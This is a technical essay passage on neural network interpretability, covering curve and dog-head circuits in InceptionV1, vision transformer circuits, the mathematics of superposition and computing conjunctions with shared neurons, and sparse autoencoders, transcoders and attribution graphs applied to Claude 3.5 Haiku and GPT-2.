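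In the next layer, high-low frequency detectors mainly help to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in the fifth layer with the largest weights from them, eight detect boundaries. A detector for vertical boundaries has positive weights both from the units that prefer fine detail on the left and from those that prefer it on the right. It responds to either arrangement because the object in focus can be on either side of the boundary. The boundary neurons combine these changes in texture with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Some neurons have negative weights from high-low frequency detectors at places where the object should continue without a break.

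### Dog heads

Showing that a neuron detects dog heads is harder than showing that one detects curves. Olah describes a neuron that responds most strongly to photographs of dog heads. He points out that a snout detector with a large field of view would respond most strongly to the same photographs, as would a detector for some fur texture that occurs only on heads. Feature visualization for this neuron produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, which is evidence against both alternatives.

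The pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads stay separate for three layers, and neurons in a fourth layer respond to heads facing either way. Each pathway detects parts that appear together in the right places. For example, its neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. At each step, the neurons in each pathway also inhibit those in the other.

Olah and colleagues remark that the mutual inhibition makes the result partly like an exclusive OR. A little arithmetic shows when. Let L and R be 1 if a left-facing or right-facing head is present at a given place, and 0 if not. With full-strength inhibition the sum is

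ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

which is 1 for either head alone and 0 for both, so it is an exact exclusive OR. With weights of −0.5 in place of −1, the sum is 1 for either head alone and also 1 for both together. That is an OR with the same output in every case where it is on, which a single ReLU neuron cannot produce. The strength of the inhibition decides which of the two the network gets.

Most of the evidence for this circuit is again the pattern of weights, but the team also tested it with one intervention. When they removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as the account predicts. Olah's slides give no error rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. Olah and colleagues also mention that eyes, fur and snouts influence the head detectors through more direct routes that bypass both pathways.

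### A car detector and what becomes of it

There is weaker evidence that the car neuron detects wheels below together with windows above. That evidence is the pattern of weights into the neuron, which is in a mid-to-late layer.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, an instance of superposition. The mixture cannot come from difficulty telling cars from dogs, since the network already had a clean car neuron. So a feature can have its own neuron in one layer and be spread over several in the next. This is a serious problem for interpreting the weights between neurons, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

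### How far to trust the examples

Olah and colleagues raised most of the objections to this work themselves, including that the neurons were hand-picked. In reply, *An Overview of Early Vision* sorts all 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families and lets anyone look up the 50 strongest connections of each neuron. It also acknowledges that the families are ad hoc and that some neurons were studied for only a few minutes. The fifth layer has many units with no simple description, including some that seem on the way to detecting animal parts but still respond to much else.

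Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. If early vision means those 1,056 neurons, then the team understood about 2,150 of the remaining 8,900, or roughly a quarter. The curve detectors belong to the best-understood part of the network, so they are weak evidence of how well the method works in the rest.

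The team also found curve detectors in three networks besides InceptionV1 (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. This suggests the detectors are not specific to one architecture. InceptionV1 has a narrow set of channels just before its high-low frequency detectors, and this bottleneck could have forced the neat split into fine and coarse detail, but the same split appeared in networks without it. Still, all of these are convolutional networks, and Olah and colleagues call their evidence for universality anecdotal. They note that two neurons in different networks can be highly correlated and yet detect different things, such as a fur texture and a dog's body.

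Another criticism is that the work is too qualitative, since someone has to look at pictures and decide that they show dog heads. Olah and colleagues answer that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result, though plenty of qualitative results have been wrong. Their better answer is that a claim about a circuit is falsifiable, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The team tested such predictions thoroughly for curves, but only once, and without numbers, for dog heads. Automatic labels have problems too. An earlier method that matched neurons to labelled concepts linked one fifth-layer neuron most closely to cats, while the team's closer look suggested that it responds to whiskers pointing left.

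### Vision transformers build curves too

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. Its neurons tend to be more polysemantic than those of convolutional networks, so the 2020 method of reading neurons one by one works less well on them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead uses sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers. The researchers labelled 6,600 of the resulting latents by hand. Sixteen participants with no background in the field rated samples of latents and raw neurons without knowing which was which, and found the latents easier to interpret in every layer.

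The second layer of one of these models contains curve detectors for different angles that together span the circle. The circuit behind one of these detectors closely resembles the one in InceptionV1. Colour-contrast latents feed a line detector, line detectors feed a curve detector, and curve and line detectors feed a more complex curve detector. This resemblance is better evidence for universality than the 2020 comparisons, because the two architectures have little in common.

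Image networks also build features for whole objects from broader ones. On a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, latents for green dominate the first six layers, latents for round shapes follow and then narrow to round fruit, and a latent that fires only for Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. For the class "freight car", the final latent receives input from latents for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars in the training photographs but is not a defining feature of them. Removing the graffiti latent, along with latents for misleading cues in six other classes, raised a score for telling the real objects apart from images with only the misleading cue from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy barely changed (0.849 to 0.848). The final detectors seem to add up evidence, as a weighted sum with a low threshold does, since a strict conjunction would not have counted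 graffiti alone towards a freight car.

Composition can also go from narrow to broad. In the same model, early latents respond to a single row, column or patch of the image, and later latents combine these into broader position detectors, such as one for the left side of an object.

The method averages each latent over all patches and links one layer of the residual stream to the next without modelling the attention heads and MLP layers in between. So it can show that green and round contribute to Granny Smith, but not whether they combine through a threshold, a product or a plain sum. The researchers tested the links by removing upstream latents and measuring how far the downstream ones fell. Their circuits scored about 54% on this test, averaged over circuit sizes, against about 36% for randomly chosen latents, so the links are real, but removing almost any latents affects much of the network.

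### Ten curve detectors or one curve feature?

The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 leave gaps between the orientations they respond to most strongly. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder to find more curve features in those gaps. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the original detectors and the additional features are slices of a single feature.

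An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each latent one direction. Fel and colleagues trained a version in which each unit is a block of several directions, so that a block can represent both how strongly a concept is present and which variant of it is there. One block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As the researchers rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activation vector traced a closed loop. When they split the loop into waves, those that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The wave that repeats twice is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, and they use it to explain why some families of curve neurons in the network repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360.

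On this account, the orientation of a curve is one continuous quantity, and each of the ten neurons responds to a range of orientations. This is consistent with the tuning curves that the Circuits team measured and with its account of the weights that feed these neurons, but it reduces the number of features, since "curve at 40 degrees" is no longer a separate one. The block had room for 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, and a large enough set of waves can describe any loop. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this and show that their result is far from a random baseline.

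Nobody has yet analysed a whole image network the way the Circuits team analysed ten neurons. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists an overall understanding of InceptionV1 as remaining work. Researchers who study transformer language models have methods for finding the smallest set of connections that reproduces a behaviour. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) calls it an open question whether such methods can recover faithful circuits in vision models, and tries to answer it.

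## How can a layer compute more detectors than it has neurons?

InceptionV1 stores its car feature across several dog neurons rather than in a dedicated neuron. A layer can store an enormous number of features this way, but it can compute far fewer new ones.

### Storing features in overlapping directions

Two features can share a single number. Let h = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. Then ReLU(h) recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂, unless both features are on. In that case h is 0 and both readings are wrong.

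Sharing the number reduces the error when the features are rare. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. A network that reserves the number for x₁ gets x₁ exactly right, but can do no better for x₂ than output p every time, which gives a mean squared error of p(1 − p). A network that shares the number gets both features wrong when both are on, which happens with probability p², and makes no other errors, so its total error is 2p². Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0099 without sharing and 0.0002 with it. The ReLU is essential because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a purely linear read-out leaves at least half of the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

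Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2022 with small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer numbers, Wx, and reconstruct the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were common, but kept all five when they were rare, arranging their directions as a regular pentagon.

Five features can be represented by directions of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When one feature is on, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' too, but it also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. The false readings are an example of interference, the error that one feature causes in another's reading because their directions overlap.

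With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give the classical limit. If n directions of length 1 share d dimensions, some pair must have a dot product of at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

in absolute value. For three directions in a plane this is 1/2, which an equilateral triangle achieves. For 10,000 directions in 100 dimensions it is about 0.1, and for any larger number of directions it stays close to 1/√d.

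Even random directions can come close to the limit. The same expression without the square root is the smallest possible average of the squared interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured seven sets of random directions, and all came within 0.05% of that minimum. Low interference in a trained network is therefore not evidence that training arranged the features efficiently.

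The number of features that are on at once matters more than the number stored. In 1,000 dimensions, two feature directions typically overlap by about 0.03. If ten features are on and their overlaps with another feature have random signs, they change its reading by about √10 × 0.03 = 0.1. If the overlaps all have the same sign, 16 active features are enough to move the reading from 0 to 0.5, halfway to a false "on". Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove versions of both statements for n features in d dimensions. With suitable directions, a bias and a ReLU identify exactly which features are on for nearly all random patterns if the number of active features is at most of order d/log n. For this to work on every pattern, the number can be at most of order √d.

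### Computing every pair with shared neurons

A stored feature only has to be readable, but a conjunction is a new nonlinear function of the input, so a neuron's ReLU has to compute it. A set of 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, and giving each pair its own neuron would be wasteful.

Hänni and colleagues have the detectors share neurons instead. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1. It outputs 0 if at most one feature in its subset is on, 1 if two are on and 2 if three are on. To detect whether features A and B are both on, a later layer averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets include both.

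Suppose the layer has 20,000 neurons, and each subset includes any given feature with probability 0.05. A subset then contains about 50 features, and about 50 neurons have both A and B in their subsets. If exactly three features are on, the expected readings for "A and B" are as follows.

| Features that are on | Reading for "A and B" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.05 |
| A, C and D | 0.10 |
| C, D and E | 0.007 |

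When A and B are both on, every shared neuron outputs at least 1, and the few whose subsets also include C output 2. When A is on without B, a shared neuron fires only if its subset includes C or D. When neither is on, it fires only if its subset includes at least two of C, D and E. A threshold of 0.5 therefore separates the true case from the false ones. The layer has about one neuron for every 25 pairs, and each neuron helps compute about 1,250 conjunctions.

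Sparsity bounds the error because false contributions come from other active features. Suppose 20 features are on, including A but not B. On average, each neuron shared by A and B now receives input from about one other active feature, and the reading rises to 0.95. A reading near 1 could then mean that A and B are both on with few other features, or that A is on without B but with many other features.

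The readings in the table are averages. With 50 shared neurons, the middle reading typically falls between 0.06 and 0.14, and the error for some pairs could be much larger. To guarantee an error below ε for every pair on every sparse input, the theorem uses a wider layer, whose width grows as (log m)⁸/ε² for m features. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features, which is one-twentieth of the number of pairs. But for 1,000 features it is about 97 million, far more than the number of pairs. The theorem describes how the width scales, and it gives little indication of the layer size a practical network would need.

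### When the inputs overlap too

In the examples so far, every feature has had its own input. In a transformer's residual stream the features already overlap, so a neuron that reads one of them also picks up interference from the others.

The paper gives two different widths for this case. Its abstract says about m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors, while Theorem 2 in its body says about √m. A rough noise calculation shows which one fits the construction. Suppose m features share d dimensions, and the layer also has d neurons. Each feature can be read with an error of about 1/√d. Ignoring logarithms, each neuron has m/√d features in its subset, and if their errors have random signs, they add up to

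√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √(m/d^1.5)

The noise is small only if d is well above m^(2/3). For a million features and 10,000 neurons, the noise is about 1, as large as the signal, so the layer must be somewhat wider. With √m = 1,000 neurons, the noise would be about 5.6. The appendix derives the √m figure from a more general theorem, but that theorem requires the inputs to have less interference than a layer with √m neurons allows. So the random-subset construction needs about m^(2/3) neurons, as the abstract says.

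A single layer needs fewer neurons if its results only have to be readable once. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, a layer with dense random weights makes all the conjunctions readable even if m is d³ or any other fixed power of d. Each reading averages over the whole layer, which reduces the noise. A single layer can therefore achieve the √m in Theorem 2, or use even fewer neurons, but by a different construction from the one in the theorem's proof.

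The m^(2/3) figure matters again when the results of one layer feed the next, because small errors can otherwise grow exponentially with depth. The paper therefore alternates the AND layers with layers that correct errors. A correction layer reads every feature, writes it as +1 or −1 into a random set of neurons and rounds each neuron to a nearby whole number. ReLUs can do the rounding. For example,

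3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

is 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3, so it removes any error smaller than 1/3. Each neuron in the correction layer again adds up the errors of about m/√d features, which leads to the same m^(2/3). The result covers circuits of any polynomial depth, with twice as many layers as the circuit has, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

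### Why a feature has to be readable with small error

Rounding works only if the errors are already small, so Hänni and colleagues require every feature to be readable with a small error, not merely separable by some threshold.

To see the difference, suppose a feature is present whenever a number x₁ between −1 and 1 is positive. A threshold at 0 separates the two cases perfectly. But inputs with and without the feature can be arbitrarily close together, and the output of a ReLU layer with fixed weights can change only at a limited rate. So no such layer can output nearly 1 for every input with the feature and nearly 0 for every input without it.

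The claim by Hänni and colleagues that no MLP layer can make the conjunction of two such features separable is too strong, because

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly when both are. The conjunction is separable, but the gap between "on" and "off" can be as small as it was in the inputs. If interference from some other feature raises the reading of x₁ by 0.01, the first feature appears to be present for every x₁ between −0.01 and 0, and no later rounding step can tell these readings from correct ones.

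### How few neurons are enough?

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower limit on the number of neurons by counting. Suppose a network's weights determine which m′ conjunctions it computes and their output order. There are at least m′! possible orders, and each requires different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits. For a million conjunctions, that is about 18.5 million bits. A layer with n inputs and n neurons has n² weights, so at one byte per weight a single layer would need at least 1,500 neurons.

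In general, if the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, the number of neurons needed to compute m′ features grows at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The bound still holds if the network may be wrong on some fraction of the inputs. The number of dimensions needed to store m′ features grows much more slowly, as log m′, if a fixed number of them are active at once.

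Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit, with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons. It computes the conjunctions exactly, so its layers can be chained without error correction. If each input affects only a few conjunctions, the network assigns every conjunction its own set of neurons, called a channel, and these channels overlap. The network copies both inputs of a conjunction into its channel and computes the AND there. With v features on at once, it needs about v·2^v·log m times as many neurons. The v·2^v part is 8 for two active features and 10,240 for ten, so this construction relies on sparsity even more than the random subsets do.

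The lower bound is compatible with the result of Hänni and colleagues, whose single layer makes all m(m − 1)/2 conjunctions readable with far fewer neurons than the square root of that number. The two results concern different tasks. Computing every pair is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pair is wanted, and that information is in the read-out. In Adler and Shavit's setting, the network has to pick out particular conjunctions and pack them into its output, which is closer to what a layer inside a larger network has to do.

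The bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any list of conjunctions, given the right weights. A particular list might have regularities that allow a smaller network. Adler and Shavit conclude that developers can prune or compress a model only so far before it loses abilities. Shi and colleagues reply that this conclusion would require showing that the model's task meets the assumptions of the proof.

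### One hundred functions from fifty neurons

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Braun and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a network of 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 input features. Each feature was zero on most inputs and could otherwise be positive or negative. Without superposition, the obvious solution is to give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, which Braun and colleagues took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

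Bhagat and colleagues objected that part of the task was linear. The original model embedded the features in random directions in a larger space and added its input to its output. Because random directions overlap slightly, the task was equivalent to fitting

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that mixes the features a little. According to Shi and colleagues, the advantage over the obvious solution disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, and it was largest at a particular strength of mixing. The curves came from single training runs, and the full mechanism remains unexplained. Even so, the original result is not good evidence for shared computation, because a network can reduce its loss by fitting the mixing term.

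Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing term. With the usual squared-error loss (L²), the network still computed only half of the features. When they changed the loss to the fourth power of the error (L⁴), it computed all 100 about equally well.

One error of 1 adds 1 to both the squared loss and the fourth-power loss. Sixteen errors of 0.3 add 1.44 to the squared loss but only 0.13 to the fourth-power loss. The fourth-power loss therefore favours the many small errors that shared neurons produce, while the squared loss favours the single large one. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution as 4.

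The trained network resembles the random-subset construction. Each feature has large positive weights, about 0.34, to five to seven of the 50 neurons and weights close to zero to the others. Each neuron helps encode 10 to 12 features. The output weights nearly invert the input weights, so the network reads each feature mainly from the neurons that encode it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by moving the activation values that one feature produced onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tried, the largest output then corresponded to the other feature. They also replaced the weights with a simplified version with the same pattern of connections but only three adjustable numbers. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the solution that ignores half of the features.

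Interference also makes the outputs smaller. An active feature leaks into the outputs of features that share its neurons, so the network scales all its outputs down. For example, an input of 0.5 produces an output of about 0.41.

Borobia and colleagues found the same contrast between losses in 400 small networks. Those trained with squared error had 18 to 32 times the minimum possible interference, while those trained with the fourth power were within 0.02% of the minimum. Random directions also reach the minimum, so reaching it doesn't show that training found an especially good arrangement.

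This is fairly strong evidence that a trained layer can compute more functions than it has neurons, though only twice as many in this case. The functions are also simpler than conjunctions, since each depends on a single input. The result also depends on the loss. Developers train language models to assign a high probability to the next token, and it isn't clear which of the two losses this objective resembles.

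### A dense solution to the AND problem

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the conjunctions themselves. The main network had 100 on-off inputs, exactly three of them on at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons, followed by a linear read-out for each pair of inputs. There are 4,950 pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron. Newgas also weighted the training examples so that the rare cases with one or both inputs of a pair on counted as much as the common case with neither on.

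The network learned to compute the conjunctions, but it did not use the random-subset construction, in which most weights are zero. Instead, every neuron had a substantial weight from every input, and each neuron's weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. There was no discernible pattern in which inputs got which value.

For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to the signs of their weights on those two inputs. The table below gives each class's output with a bias of 0.05, ignoring all other inputs.

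| v₁ | v₂ | Both positive | Only v₁ positive | Only v₂ positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although none of the four columns is an AND, the read-out can compute one by adding the "both positive" and "both negative" columns, subtracting the other two and multiplying by 4. The result is 0, 0, 0 and 1. This works because the ReLU sets negative totals to 0. Without it, the four columns would cancel in every row. Other combinations of the same columns produce an OR or an exclusive OR.

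In the dense network, the read-out for each pair uses the whole layer, so it averages away more noise than in the random-subset construction. Newgas estimates that, with s inputs on and d neurons, the variance of a reading is of order s²/d in the dense network and s/√d in the random-subset construction, up to logarithmic factors. For three active inputs and 1,000 neurons, these are 0.009 and 0.09, ignoring constants. The estimate is not rigorous, and the advantage disappears as more inputs are on. With ten or more of the 100 inputs on, the networks often learned a degenerate solution, such as adding the two inputs instead of computing their AND.

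Training probably also favours dense solutions because weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. One weight of 1 adds 1 to that sum, while 100 weights of 0.01 add 0.01 in total. The networks kept the dense solution even in layers with enough neurons to give each conjunction its own, so a network with room for dedicated detectors may still not use them.

Newgas's networks don't test every part of the problem, since the inputs and outputs didn't overlap and the read-out had as many weights as it needed. The binary weights are unlikely to appear outside toy models and improve on random weights only by a constant factor. The more important result is that the specificity appears only in the read-out. Each neuron responds to a broad mixture of inputs, so someone who studied the neurons one at a time would find no conjunctions, even though weighted sums of the neurons compute 4,950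 of them.

Trained toy networks don't always distribute the work this widely. According to Adler and Shavit, their channels also emerged in small networks that learned logical formulas by ordinary training. The evidence from larger models is indirect. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which found that language models represent some two-word phrases with small groups of neurons rather than single neurons. They also cite experiments on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output. Error correction would produce this result, but they call it weak evidence.

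## How do researchers find features and the connections that build them?

The Circuits team could study InceptionV1 one neuron at a time because many of its neurons respond to one recognisable thing. When a layer spreads its features over many neurons, researchers must find the directions that represent features and then work out how earlier directions produce later ones. The most common approach is to train a second network, which is easier to interpret, on the activations of the first. Others work on the weights, either by training a model with few nonzero weights or by splitting an ordinary model's weights into parts.

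### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation vector x from one place in a model. It gives out a long list of latent activations f, most of them zero, and a reconstruction of x:

f = φ(W_e x + b_e)

reconstruction = W_d f + b_d

Each row of W_e is the direction that one latent detects, and the matching column of W_d is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The function φ sets small or negative values to zero. It can be a ReLU or a JumpReLU, which keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for active latents. The latents come without labels, so researchers afterwards look at the texts on which each one fires and describe what those texts have in common.

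The penalty makes the latents line up with features. In the earlier two-coordinate example, feature A alone gives activations of (3, 4) and feature B alone gives (4, −3). An autoencoder with latents for the separate coordinates can reconstruct both vectors perfectly, but it needs two active latents each time. An autoencoder with latents along A and B needs only one active latent each time, so its penalty is lower.

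The size of the penalty sets the balance between error and sparsity. Suppose each active latent adds 0.3 to the loss. Including a feature of strength 2 removes a squared error of 4, so it lowers the loss overall. Including a feature of strength 0.5 removes only 0.25, so leaving it out gives a lower loss. A larger penalty produces shorter descriptions that leave more out, and it can distort which features the autoencoder learns.

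A sparse autoencoder identifies which features are present at one place in a model, but not how the model computed them. Marks and colleagues connected latents from different layers into sparse feature circuits. They used gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change, to estimate the effect of each latent and connection, and kept those with the largest effects. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these circuits contain thousands of latents and hundreds of thousands of connections.

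### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two equations but a different target. It takes in the vector that enters an MLP layer and is trained to produce the vector that leaves it. Each latent therefore replaces a piece of the layer's computation, and you can read connections between latents from the weights.

Latent i adds its activation aᵢ times its output direction dᵢ to the residual stream. A latent j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own input direction eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j is

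aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product of latent i's decoder vector dᵢ and latent j's encoder vector eⱼ is a fixed number called a virtual weight. If dᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ is (1, 0.5), the virtual weight is 1, so latent i at strength 3 always adds 3 to latent j's input sum. Between two sparse autoencoders on either side of an MLP layer, latent i's influence on latent j would pass through the layer's neurons, and its size would depend on what else was active.

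Many of these virtual weights are meaningless. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025, *Circuit Tracing*) examined a latent that fires when the next word is likely to be the name of a game. Many of its strongest connections led to unrelated latents. Because millions of directions overlap in the residual stream, two latents that never fire on the same text can have a large virtual weight between them that the model never uses.

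To filter these out, the team multiplied each weight by the average of aᵢaⱼ divided by the average of aⱼ. Weights between latents that never fire together become zero, and many more of the remaining connections for the game latent made sense. But the correction can also make a tiny weight look important because its two latents often fire together. It also misses inhibitory connections. If latent i always silences latent j, the two never fire together, so the corrected weight is zero however important the connection is. For example, if an inhibitory window input stops a car detector from firing on buses, that input would be missing from the detector's diagram.

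### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Models often amplify the same feature over several layers, and one cross-layer latent can replace the whole chain. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen latents in a row, while the cross-layer version put them all in layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read but may misrepresent the model. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version hid.

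The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5%.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces what the team calls a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Because errors add up over the layers, the team corrects the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add back the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed at every layer and position, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on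 that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original because it is built to do so, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way.

With these parts frozen, the direct connections between latents are linear. The attribution graph for a prompt has a node for each active latent, input token, likely output and correction (called an error node). The value of an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. The edges into a latent add up to its total input before the threshold is applied.

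Suppose a latent with a threshold of 2.5 receives edges of 2, 1.5 and −0.5. They total 3, so it fires. Removing either positive input would lower the total to 1.5 or less and the latent would not fire, so it computes an AND of the two on this prompt. If it instead received two edges of 3, either would be enough alone, so it would compute an OR. You therefore need the threshold as well as the edges to tell an AND from an OR.

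The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. On one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a milder one left 236. A score for the share of important nodes' input that comes from latents and tokens rather than errors fell from 0.87 to 0.70 between the two settings.

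Researchers then group the remaining latents by hand. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, but the team treats them as one because only the word's first letter matters here. Groups for "Digital" and "Analytics" feed a group that promotes outputs beginning with "DA", and suppressing either word's group in the original model weakened the "DA" group. Grouping is necessary partly because individual latents are so narrow. For twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", the team found no latent that was active on all of them.

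In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team estimates that it got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published case studies come from these successes, so they don't show how well the method works on an arbitrary prompt. One failure involved a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no inputs, so the team couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

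The graphs also omit inactive latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed latents don't appear, so the graph doesn't show why the model answers. The team found them by comparing that question with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

### A replication on GPT-2

An independent test is easier to judge when researchers already know part of the mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests circuit tracing on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the probability of years after the starting year and lower the probability of earlier years.

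The Goodfire researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents. About 79 were active per token, and the replacement model reached 59% token accuracy, which they consider consistent with the original work. Using the attribution graph for the 1711 prompt, they found latents that fire before large numbers and promote later years, as they had hoped.

The details differed from the known mechanism. One of the most influential latents promotes high years whatever the starting year is, so it raises 62 even when the war began in 90. Another contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and promotes years from about 10 to 30. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied cover a wide range of starting years. The replication shows that another group can build the tool and use it to find relevant latents, but the tool divided the computation differently from the model's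 neurons. Some of the difference may arise because the Goodfire researchers chose the latents using a graph for a single prompt.

### Explaining why a head attends where it does

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the original graph shows little more than a connection from the earlier "B". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. *DifFRACT (2026)* applies circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1 with the same restriction.

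Kamath and colleagues, who split attention scores into pairs of features for the "Aunt Sally" prompt, also had to identify which heads carry each edge. This is hard with transcoders because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers an edge crosses. If each layer has 12 heads, information can pass through one head or none at each layer, so an edge crossing five layers has 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes. The team therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The drawback is that connections through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied.

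On the multiple-choice question, the responsible attention heads matched a "correct answer" feature at the option with a feature at the end of the prompt for needing to answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's choice.

Explaining individual examples doesn't always reveal the rule behind them. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviours. It links the two tokens of a year ("1" and the three digits that follow), links the parts of a long word, and attends from one line break to the previous one. Explanations of single examples suggested that the year behaviour holds from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

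Another head picks out places that don't belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. This happens because the head's projection weights change the cosine similarity between the vectors for a country and its own cities from +0.17 to −0.47, while foreign cities are at about zero. The head thus uses a broad similarity between places to detect a specific mismatch. However, many of the texts on which it is most active don't clearly fit this account, and the researchers say they only partly understand the head.

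Other researchers try to make attention easier to analyse. Lee and colleagues find matching query and key features without training an autoencoder. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training (2025)* describes further training that makes a model's attention patterns sparse. Across ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution.

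### Training a model with few weights

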